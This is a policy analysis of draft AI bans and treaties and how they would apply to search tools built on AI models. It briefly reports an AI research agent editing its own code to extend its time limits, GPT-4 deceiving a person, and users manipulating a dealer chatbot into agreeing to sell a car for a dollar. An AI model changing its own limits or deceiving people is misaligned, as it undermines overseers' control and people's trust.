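| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those trained with less than 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those at or above 10^24 FLOP that are in no higher tier | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop training if the system scores 80 per cent on any of certain tests |
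| High concern | Those at or near the frontier, or with an ability that could pose a major security risk | Get separate permits for hardware, training, holding the weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would define these within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The bill protects existing systems with a grandfather clause. For new ones, it offers a fast track with a form of less than two pages and no application fee. Its nine examples of systems that should qualify are self-driving cars, navigation systems, recommendation engines, fraud detection, weather forecasting, tools for finding mineral deposits, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators.

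The fast track would save a developer a lot of work. On the ordinary route, a company that wanted to train a high-concern model would have to state the maximum capabilities it intended the model to have and explain why they were safe. It would also need a theory of how the model's abilities would develop and a plan in case the theory proved wrong. To release the model, it would need evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning roughly that it would reliably do what its developers wanted. Three randomly chosen officials would decide on each application within 60 days.

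*Reason* objected that the agency would govern a wide range of systems, "from weather forecasting to weapons". The centre's director replied that the bill explicitly exempts weather models (Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). Both have a point, since a developer on the fast track still has to fill in a form. But the dispute hardly matters for the weather models of the time. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading 2023 model, on 32 of its own chips for about four weeks. Even at full speed, those chips would have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fiftieth of the lowest threshold, so GraphCast would not have needed a form.

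A revised bill from the Center for AI Policy (2025) exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training, and any that makes narrow AI "with limited applications". A small developer could use its accounts to prove that it is under the spending limit, and so would not have to argue about what "narrow" means.

### A narrow purpose does not make a model narrow

Mowshowitz supports much of the 2024 bill, though he thinks its threshold of 10^24 FLOP is too low. He objects to the fast track because it depends on what people use a system for, while the danger comes mainly from what the underlying system can do. He finds the list less convincing towards the end, because an image generator that takes "typically no more than thirty words of text" could still do frightening things. He sees the argument for leaving alone someone who fine-tunes a large model for a recommendation engine,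 and suspects the drafters mostly had such jobs in mind. But he wants to be sure nobody abuses the fast track to train something dangerous.

Mowshowitz quotes another reader of the bill, Jules Robins, who explains how even an honest developer might use the fast track for a very general model. Economic forecasting is on the fast-track list, and the best way to predict supply and demand may be to forecast what will happen across the whole world. A company could therefore train a very general model for that narrow purpose.

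The opposite problem is more common, because companies often sell a general model as a narrow tool. In 2023 a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, put a customer-service chatbot on its website that ran on ChatGPT. Visitors soon got it to write computer programs, and one got it to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. Because the dealer intended it for customer service, it would count as a narrow tool under a purpose test, although it could do much of what ChatGPT could do.

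Regulators can't observe a developer's intent directly, so a purpose test has to specify what counts as evidence of it. The EU's AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A regulator can check these before anyone is harmed, and a company can't easily advertise a product for one use and tell the regulator another. But the company writes all of these documents. A general-purpose model also has no single purpose to declare, which is perhaps why Mowshowitz found it "kind of weird" that the 2024 bill asks for one when a developer registers a training plan.

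A tool's type can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2024, a month after the Center for AI Policy published its list, Google began putting AI-written answers at the top of search results across the United States. In July 2025, Perplexity, a company known for its AI search engine, released a web browser with an assistant that could send emails and shop for the user. An assistant that spends money can do harm that a list of links can't, even though to Perplexity's customers it was a new feature from a search company.

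The owner of the search tool could make the same change in an afternoon by connecting her supplier's model to an email account. If the law exempts "search engines" without defining them, she could argue that her tool still qualifies. The 2024 bill would require a developer to get a new permit before adding features that the original training permit did not include. That would address the problem, but Mowshowitz was unsure what counted as a feature, and a strict reading might include a new button for clearing the chat history.

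An agency could instead update the list, but it would have trouble keeping pace with products that change monthly. LawAI, a legal research institute, cites estimates from several US agencies that writing a rule takes from six months to more than four years.

### What "tool AI" would leave free

Some supporters of a ban would define the permitted systems by their traits. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sets out the best-developed version of this approach in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He considers three traits: autonomy (acting without much human involvement), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (handling them very well). He would forbid only systems that are strong in all three, and he calls the rest "tool AI".

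The systems that worry Aguirre least have just one of these traits. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is extremely capable at one game. Systems with two traits are more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre would allow them but expects them to need careful management. The search tool probably belongs in this group, since its model is general and capable but only answers questions. If its owner lets it send emails and make purchases, it gains some autonomy and moves closer to the forbidden group.

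This is better than a list because the search tool's status depends on what it does, not what its owner calls it. But all three traits are matters of degree, and Aguirre does not say how much autonomy is too much. He proposes that people stay closely involved in what a system does and make the key decisions. If the system acts alone, its developer must guarantee limits on its actions, state the probability that the guarantee fails, and justify that estimate.

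Such a guarantee would be demanding. Even if a developer showed that an assistant took a forbidden action at most once in a million requests, an assistant handling ten million requests a day could still take ten forbidden actions daily. Aguirre hopes developers will eventually prove mathematically that a system has certain properties, such as that a person can always shut it down. He says they can do this now for quite short programs and simple properties, and describes extending it to AI as very ambitious. Until then, a law requiring such proof would ban most AI agents, including many harmless ones.

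Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" if they stopped at tool AI, because scientists could use narrow systems to speed up their own work. He accepts that cures for some diseases would come later and counts that as a real loss.

ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, makes a similar distinction more loosely. Its *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 British parliamentarians support, contrasts superintelligence with "specialised AIs" that advance science and medicine, but does not define "specialised". In the podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, the group's founder says he wants to keep AI "as a tool" and not "as a successor species".

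The group's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, is more specific. It aims to prevent human extinction from AI for at least 20 years. *Critique of The Narrow Path* (starship006, 2024) lists the plan's conditions as no AI that improves other AIs, can break out of its environment, is "unbounded", or has superhuman general intelligence. These conditions don't mention purpose, so a cancer-research system that could break out of its environment would still violate them. starship006 considers the conditions fairly costly and expects the policies needed to meet them to be unpopular.

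### How MIRI's draft protects models already in use

MIRI's draft treaty would keep existing models usable mainly by not banning their use, much as California's SB 27 would let companies keep serving customers. Scher and colleagues give current versions of ChatGPT as an example of what AI chips could legitimately continue to run, though the draft would still limit further training of those models.

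This protection would be less secure in countries that did not join the treaty. The draft sets a presumption against any sale of AI chips to those countries. Scher and colleagues say members could also stop non-members from renting chips or using models over the internet. A search company in a non-member country could then lose access to the model it uses, even though the treaty would allow the same model in member countries.

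The draft leaves existing models alone because its drafters thought them too weak to do great harm just by running. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, or substantially automate AI research, they would also want controls on its use. Their assumption about existing models looks weaker now that METR estimates that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Existing models can also improve without further training, so the treaty's technical body would watch for new prompting methods that make them much more capable.

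A safe harbour for existing systems also gives companies a reason to hurry. When Congress banned new machine guns for civilians in May 1986, it let owners keep those already registered, and manufacturers rushed to register more before the deadline. An AI company that expected a ban might likewise rush to finish a training run. Drafters could prevent this by protecting only models released before the bill was introduced.

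The draft leaves exceptions for new specialised systems to officials' judgement. The technical body may grant them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe. An exception can allow a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a smaller one. Either the United States or China can veto an exception. The version from If Anyone Builds It required a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council, so no single country could block one. A German carmaker might get its exception faster under the newer draft, but the United States or China could refuse it to protect its own carmakers.

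Many narrow tools would not need an exception, because the draft by Scher and colleagues does not restrict training below 10^22 FLOP, whatever its purpose. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, since it should not cover obviously safe software such as spellcheckers or image recognition, but training a spellchecker takes far less compute than that threshold.

### Why a purpose test works for chemicals

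The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member countries, combines a ban with a purpose test. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless people intend them for permitted purposes and the "types and quantities are consistent" with those purposes. These include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons.

Phosgene, for example, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics and foam. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year has to be declared, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes can expect inspections. If a company made 10,000 tonnes and its plastics accounted for only 9,000, it would have to explain the other 1,000. The limits are much lower for nerve agents such as sarin, which have hardly any peaceful uses. A country may hold no more than a tonne of the most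 dangerous chemicals in total, and a medical laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year without declaring it.

The purpose test also covers chemicals that are not on the Convention's lists. Chlorine is unlisted because cities need it to clean water, but Syrian forces broke the Convention when they dropped barrels of it on towns.

Such a broad test can also cover cases nobody intended. In 2006 and 2007 a Pennsylvania woman, Carol Anne Bond, spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Convention, because revenge is not a peaceful purpose. In 2014, after seven years of litigation, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the law to cover a local assault like this one.

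The test is workable for chemicals because inspectors can weigh them and because using a chemical for one purpose uses it up. Phosgene that has been made into foam, for example, can no longer be put in a shell. But a model can answer a tax question and help someone break into a network at the same time, and neither use depletes it. Inspectors also can't infer a model's purpose from the number of copies, since one copy is enough for either use.

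The Convention's approach would fit training better. The owner of the search tool needs about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP to train her small ranking model. If she booked enough chips for 10^25 FLOP, more than 50,000 times as much, an inspector could reasonably doubt that she was only training a ranking model. The inspector could also look at the type of data, because a ranking model has little use for millions of worked mathematics problems. A drafter could therefore exempt large training runs for a stated purpose, as long as the compute and data were consistent with it. That would not help with an existing general model sold as a search tool.

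### Europe bans uses and exempts research

Unlike a frontier ban, the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI however small the model is, although its duties for general-purpose models depend partly on training compute. Since February 2025 nobody in the EU may use AI to give people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment, to predict crimes from personality alone or, except for medical or safety reasons, to infer employees' emotions at work. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

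These rules can make the same software legal for one purpose and illegal for another. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, a call centre may not use AI to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not stop it from using AI to track its customers' anger or impatience.

On 2 December 2026 the Act also began to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and AI that produces child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. A compute limit would not stop such apps, because a developer can build one on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator from 2022 that took 150,000 chip-hours to train. Even if the chips had run at full speed, training would have used about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of MIRI's limit.

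General-purpose products also make it harder to ban particular uses. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's general assistant, to undress women in photographs on the social network X. Nobody had sold Grok as a nudification app, so a ban covering only apps advertised for that purpose would have missed it. A regulator has to consider what the product lets people do.

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, but it does cover tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems built and used only for scientific research. A laboratory in Paris could therefore develop software that reads workers' emotions, as long as no employer used it. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would let people keep using a powerful model that already exists but would bar laboratories from training a new one like it.

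Each design suits the harm it is meant to prevent. A nudification model causes no harm until someone gives it a photograph, so Europe can wait until the product exists with little risk. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once such a system existed, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which would take more invasive measures. A research exemption would allow the activity that MIRI's draft is mainly meant to stop.

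Because laws target different harms, a product can be low-risk under one law and illegal under another. Clearview AI, an American company, lets police search billions of photographs from the web for a matching face. This is a search engine in the ordinary sense, and search engines are on the Center for AI Policy's list. The EU's AI Act bans using AI to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet.

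## Would a search tool that uses an AI model be covered?

The answer depends largely on how a firm builds its search tool. One firm may only send text to another company's model, while another trains a model itself. Five designs cover most of the range:

- (a) **Hosted tool:** a website finds documents and sends them, with the user's question, to a frontier model on a supplier's servers.
- (b) **Self-hosted tool:** the same website runs an open model, unchanged, on two new eight-chip H100 servers in its own office.
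- (c) **Ranking model:** a firm trains a model with 300 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, to sort documents by relevance. This takes about 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or 100 hours on one rented H100, and costs about $250.
- (d) **Own language model:** a firm trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, to write the answers. This takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and about $1 million in chip rental.
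- (e) **Research agent:** an agent searches papers, then writes and runs machine-learning experiments, using a hosted frontier model and rented chips.

Real products often combine these designs. Perplexity has let paying customers choose among models from several suppliers, and in 2025 it built a model called Sonar by further training Meta's Llama 3.3. OpenScholar, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, searches 45 million scientific papers. Its developers trained their own ranking model, and a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters writes the answers.

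OpenAI's deep research, released in 2025, reads web pages for up to half an hour before it writes a report, and can run Python code as it works. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in 2024, is a full example of design (e). It proposes an idea, checks it against published papers, writes the code, runs the experiment and drafts a paper, at a cost of about $15 per paper.

### Five designs against five drafts

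The table assumes that the hosted models are today's leading general-purpose ones, that none of the firms spends close to $1 billion a year on AI research, and that only the self-hosted tool needs new hardware. It takes the wording that decides coverage under S. 5493, the Sanders–Casar bill, from Reason and Roll Call, and the equivalent wording for SB 27 from Lifland and colleagues.

| Design | MIRI's draft | S. 5493 | UK bill | SB 27 | S. 4214 (data centres) |
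|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Hosted tool | Not covered ("continued use of current AI technology") | Unclear ("deploy") | Not covered ("serious damage") | Not covered ("more than $1B") | Not covered ("construction or upgrading") |
| (b) Self-hosted tool | Not covered ("greater than 16 H100-equivalents") | Unclear ("possess") | Not covered ("serious damage") | Not covered ("more than $1B") | Unclear, probably not ("at scale") |
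| (c) Ranking model | Not covered ("require no approval or monitoring") | Not covered ("could lead to") | Unclear ("persons developing AI systems") | Not covered ("more than $1B") | Not covered ("construction or upgrading") |
| (d) Own language model | Covered, but legal if approved ("must be approved and monitored") | Unclear ("deceive humans") | Covered by a duty to take precautions ("persons developing AI systems") | Not covered ("more than $1B") | Not covered ("construction or upgrading") |
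| (e) Research agent | Unclear ("research that advances towards ASI") | Covered ("automate") | Covered unless a person approves each stage ("material autonomy") | Not covered ("more than $1B") | Not covered ("construction or upgrading") |

More than one row applies to a firm that combines designs. For example, rows (a) and (c) both apply if the owner of the hosted tool also trains a ranking model.

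### The hosted tool under the Sanders–Casar bill

The owner of the hosted tool would break the bill's ban on precursor traits only if her supplier's model had one of the traits, a court treated that model as the relevant "system", and her use of it counted as deploying it.

The leading models probably meet the first condition. Switching to a weaker model might not help her much, since GPT-4 deceived a person in 2023. She has a better argument under the second condition. The bill, as Reason describes it, bans a system that "displays" a trait, and a tool that only summarises documents doesn't display an ability to hack.

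That argument works only if the tool is that limited. If users can type anything and her software passes it to the model unchanged, they can use the tool as a general assistant. If the software accepts only questions about her documents and discards answers about anything else, she can more plausibly say that her users don't have access to the model's other abilities.

The meaning of "deploy" also matters more to her than to a firm that uses AI only internally. California's definition would not cover the accountancy firm that gives an assistant to its own staff, but it arguably would cover a public search tool, because the tool's users are third parties. To avoid being covered, she would have to argue that those users receive answers rather than access to a model.

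The self-hosted tool is more likely to be covered, because its owner possesses the model's weights in the ordinary sense. She could still argue that the model has none of the traits, but she couldn't argue that it belongs to someone else.

### A British duty for anyone who trains a model

The British bill seems unlikely to affect a ranking model, because such a model cannot damage national security. But section 13 of ControlAI's draft requires ministers to set precautions that "persons developing AI systems" must take to avoid improving precursor skills, such as hacking. The section sets no minimum size, and the bill's definition of an AI system may be wide enough to include a model that sorts documents.

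The precautions must include screening training data for material that might improve one of the skills. Suppose a firm does this with a small classifier of 100 million parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, screening the ranking model's 100 billion tokens takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That adds about $28, or a ninth, to the $250 cost of training. Screening the data for the firm's own language model would cost about $4,200, less than half a per cent of the cost of training that model.

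The paperwork would probably cost a small firm more than the computing. The firm might have to show an inspector what it screened for, and it could be fined if it failed to comply without a reasonable excuse. But ControlAI's draft requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk. Ministers must also give Parliament their evidence that the precautions go no further than the threat requires, and review that assessment at least every six months. A sensible minister would exempt ranking models, but the firm wouldn't know whether they were exempt until the regulations came out.

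Whether the language model is covered depends partly on what it is compared with. ControlAI defines a material improvement as a meaningful increase in "the AI system's capacity". Compared with an untrained model, which has no capacity, almost any skill a new model gains is an improvement. An 8-billion-parameter model would not count as an improvement if the baseline were the best model already available. The bill doesn't specify which comparison to use. However, skills count only if the model can exercise them without meaningful human direction, so the bill would not cover a small model that can explain hacking but not carry it out.

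### The 8-billion-parameter model under MIRI's draft

The firm that trains its own language model would stay within the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because its training run uses 72 per cent of the 10^24 FLOP allowed. The largest model it could legally train on the same 15 trillion tokens would have about 11 billion parameters.

A developer couldn't avoid inspectors by using a small cluster, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take about three and a half years to finish the training run. At half their rated speed, 512 H100s would take 33 days, but they would have to be in a monitored facility, and the run would need the inspectors' approval.

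The approval might not last long. If the treaty's technical body lowered the limit tenfold a year to keep up with better training methods, the same run would become illegal after 52 days. At threefold a year, that would take about three and a half months.

The firm could avoid all this by downloading Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, which is the same size, and running it on no more than 16 H100s. But S. 5493 would make it illegal to possess the model if it had a listed trait. To comply with both, the firm might go back to a hosted model and depend on a supplier again.

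### When a search tool starts doing research

A search tool becomes a research agent when its owner lets it act on what it reads, which could take only a few lines of code. If an assistant can run Python, a user can upload a list of customers and ask which ones are likely to leave, and the assistant may train a small model to predict the answer. Few people would think of this as AI research, but some of the draft bans do not clearly distinguish the two.

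Under S. 5493, the maker of an agent like The AI Scientist would struggle to argue that people still decide what to investigate, because the agent chooses the idea, runs the experiment and writes up the result. The maker could instead argue that the experiments are too small to lead to superintelligence. The AI Scientist's early projects used small networks, including a toy language model. That defence fails if every trait on the bill's list counts automatically.

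The same agent shows how two of the traits can overlap. When some experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to change its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Sakana reported this as a safety problem. A prosecutor could describe the agent as both automating research and modifying its own functions.

ControlAI's draft British bill would allow the research agent if a person stayed in charge of the research. Under section 6, an agent has "material autonomy" if it influences the aims or methods of the research and nobody has specified or approved them "in advance of each material stage". The firm could therefore comply by adding a button for the user to approve each stage, but the draft doesn't define a stage. If the agent plans a study with 50 experiments, the user might have to click once or 50 times. The maximum penalty for getting this wrong is life in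 prison. The definition of autonomy also refers to the wrong subsection, which Parliament would presumably correct.

The British definition of AI research is also very broad. It includes work to "design, implement, train, test, optimise or validate" AI systems or their components, so it could cover an agent that trains a model to find tumours. For the main offence of developing a superintelligence, the draft explicitly rules out the defence that the work was meant to produce benefits or was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". A court might still decide that the tumour model is not covered, because an accelerant has to be an objective that would make superintelligence significantly more likely, but the firm would probably want written confirmation of this before launching the product.

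Under MIRI's draft, whether research is restricted depends on its subject, which the agent's maker doesn't choose. One customer might ask the agent to identify diseased leaves, which the draft would allow as a specific application, while another might ask for the cheapest way to train a language model, which the draft might restrict. Both experiments could stay far below 10^22 FLOP, so nobody would inspect the training. The maker would have to read customers' requests or block whole subjects, and a block on "training language models" would also stop a student from reproducing a textbook exercise.

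SB 27's waiting period would apply to a very large developer that used the agent for frontier research, but not to a start-up that used it the same way. That makes sense if the aim is to slow the companies closest to superintelligence, but not if the worry is what the agent might discover.

### Losing the model without breaking the law

Most cells in the table are marked "not covered", but they describe only what the search firm itself may do. A hosted tool still stops working if the law forces its supplier to withdraw the model. No country has yet banned a frontier model for being too capable, so the evidence of this effect comes from companies that withdrew models or restricted access for other reasons.

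In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had sold to Windsurf, a coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. The tool stayed available, but Windsurf stopped offering Claude models to free users unless they supplied their own access key. It also bought some capacity from other companies that host Claude and discounted a rival model from Google.

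The length of notice before a model is shut off makes a large difference. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. After complaints, it kept the model available to researchers. A few months later it gave six months' notice for a group of older models, some of which turned documents into lists of numbers so that a search tool could compare them. Numbers from different models can't be meaningfully compared, so each search firm using these models had to process its whole collection again, which OpenAI offered to pay for.

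Government action can also affect some uses of a model and not others. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks. It didn't close the service it sold to developers, so an Italian programmer quickly put up PizzaGPT, a simple substitute that used an OpenAI model. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while their use of tools for getting around blocks rose.

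These cases probably make a ban look less disruptive than it would be. Windsurf could turn to Google because only one supplier had cut it off, and PizzaGPT worked because its supplier still sold access another way. A ban on a trait that all the leading models share would remove them all at once, so even a firm with contracts with three suppliers might lose all three.

Open weights protect a firm from its supplier's decisions. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator. Programs that downloaded the model from that page failed, but anyone who already had the model could keep using it, and other people soon put copies online. Open weights would not give a firm this protection under a ban on possession, because putting up another copy would be a crime.

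Penalties for suppliers could also affect legal models. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office sets out a "corporate death penalty" for a company that "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. If a court dissolved a supplier over one experimental model, customers would also lose the supplier's older, lawful models unless another company took them over. Under section 17 of the British bill, a court that convicts someone of developing a superintelligence must order the forfeiture of the relevant weights and "any copy, derivative, or backup", and normally their destruction. The section does not mention innocent owners. A search firm that had downloaded an earlier model from the convicted developer might have to prove that its copy had nothing to do with the offence.

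### Old models and higher prices

A ban on training would more often leave a tool with an old model than without a model. This would affect search tools less than most products, because they can retrieve new documents. But the model would handle new vocabulary less well, and it would keep any weaknesses it had when the ban began.

Some developers would welcome a model that stayed the same. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. When asked whether numbers were prime, the newer version was right 51 per cent of the time, down from 84 per cent. Suppliers now often let customers choose a version labelled by date for this reason, but they eventually retire each version. They would have less reason to retire versions under a training ban, since they would have no better model to move customers to.

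The owner of a search tool might still have to wait for her supplier's next model after the Sanders–Casar pause ended. She could keep improving her own retrieval software, but she could not use the new model until the supplier had the charter and federal approval that Stan and Cappelletti describe.

A limit on chips would be more likely to raise her costs. Suppose her supplier charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An answer that uses 4,000 input tokens of documents and 1,000 output tokens then costs 2.7 cents. If she earns 4 cents an answer from advertising, her profit is 1.3 cents. If a shortage of data centres doubled the supplier's prices, she would lose 1.4 cents on every answer. She could send the model fewer documents or switch to a smaller one, but the answers would probably get worse.

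Search firms have already faced this kind of price increase. In August 2025 Microsoft closed the service that sold Bing search results to other companies, and recommended a replacement that cost at least 40 per cent more. Firms could pay the higher price, switch to another index or build their own, though few small companies can afford to build one.

The owner of the self-hosted tool would avoid her supplier's price increases but might have to replace her servers during a moratorium. If the two servers counted as a data centre under the U.S. Senate's S. 4214, the Department of Energy would also have to publish quarterly figures on their water use, noise and greenhouse gas emissions. The bill's sponsors probably did not intend to cover two servers in an office cupboard.

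### A clause that leaves search tools out

A drafter could settle most of the unclear cells with a short clause. The following wording is an illustration, not part of any bill:

> A person does not develop, possess or deploy a prohibited system by:
>
> (1) sending data to a model that an unaffiliated company runs, and using or passing on the answers;
>
> (2) running, without changing its weights, a model whose developer lawfully published the weights before 1 September 2026; or
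>
> (3) training a model with no more than 10^22 operations, counting all earlier training of any model it is built on.
>
> This section does not protect anyone who uses a model to automate research on general-purpose AI.

Paragraph (1) protects the hosted tool, and the word "unaffiliated" stops an AI company from moving its model into a subsidiary and claiming to be a customer. Paragraph (2) protects the self-hosted tool. The ranking model is below the limit in paragraph (3) by a factor of more than fifty. The firm that trains its own language model gets no protection, and neither does a research agent that works on general-purpose models. The last sentence would not remove protection from an agent that trains a tumour detector.

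The first paragraph leaves a loophole for software that makes a hosted model more capable. A start-up could connect thousands of copies of a legal model into an untested system, and the ban wouldn't apply as long as the start-up only sent data and used the answers. The supplier might notice and cut off access, but the law wouldn't require the start-up to stop.

The second paragraph would permanently protect any dangerous model that is already publicly available. If researchers found in 2028 that an old open model could help design a pathogen, the legislature would have to pass another law before it could tell people to delete their copies. Limiting the protection to five years would reduce this problem but create uncertainty for firms that had built products on the model.

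Paragraph (3) creates a different problem because it counts a model's original training as well as any new training. A law firm that fine-tunes the smallest Llama 3 model on its contracts would lose the protection, because Meta's original training alone exceeds the limit. Counting only the new training would protect the law firm, but it would also protect someone who trained the same model on papers about dangerous viruses.

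None of this would keep the supplier's model online. To address that, a drafter could require suppliers to give existing customers 180 days to move, unless the regulator found an immediate danger. OpenAI gave the search firms about that long in 2023. The drawback is that a model the legislature considered too dangerous to sell would keep running for half a year.

### A clause that brings them in

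A legislature that wanted to close these gaps could write something much broader. This, too, is only an illustration:

> Without a licence, no person may train, hold or run a machine-learning model, or offer a product that relies on one, regardless of who trained the model or how small it is.

All five designs would need a licence. Nobody could avoid this requirement by using a subsidiary, keeping a model small or calling a general assistant a search engine, and courts would not have to decide whether a website "deploys" the model behind it. A regulator could also see who depended on a model before ordering its supplier to withdraw it.

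But the clause would also cover spam filters, phone keyboards and a school's translation software. If a million businesses applied and an official spent two hours on each application, the first round would take about 1,100 officials a full year. The regulator could grant most licences automatically, but then it would learn little about the applicants beyond their names.

The clause would still miss search tools run from abroad, unless the government also blocked foreign websites. A user could switch to a foreign tool in the same browser, and the domestic firm that had paid for a licence would lose the customer. Even with a block, some users would get around it, as many Italians apparently did in 2023.
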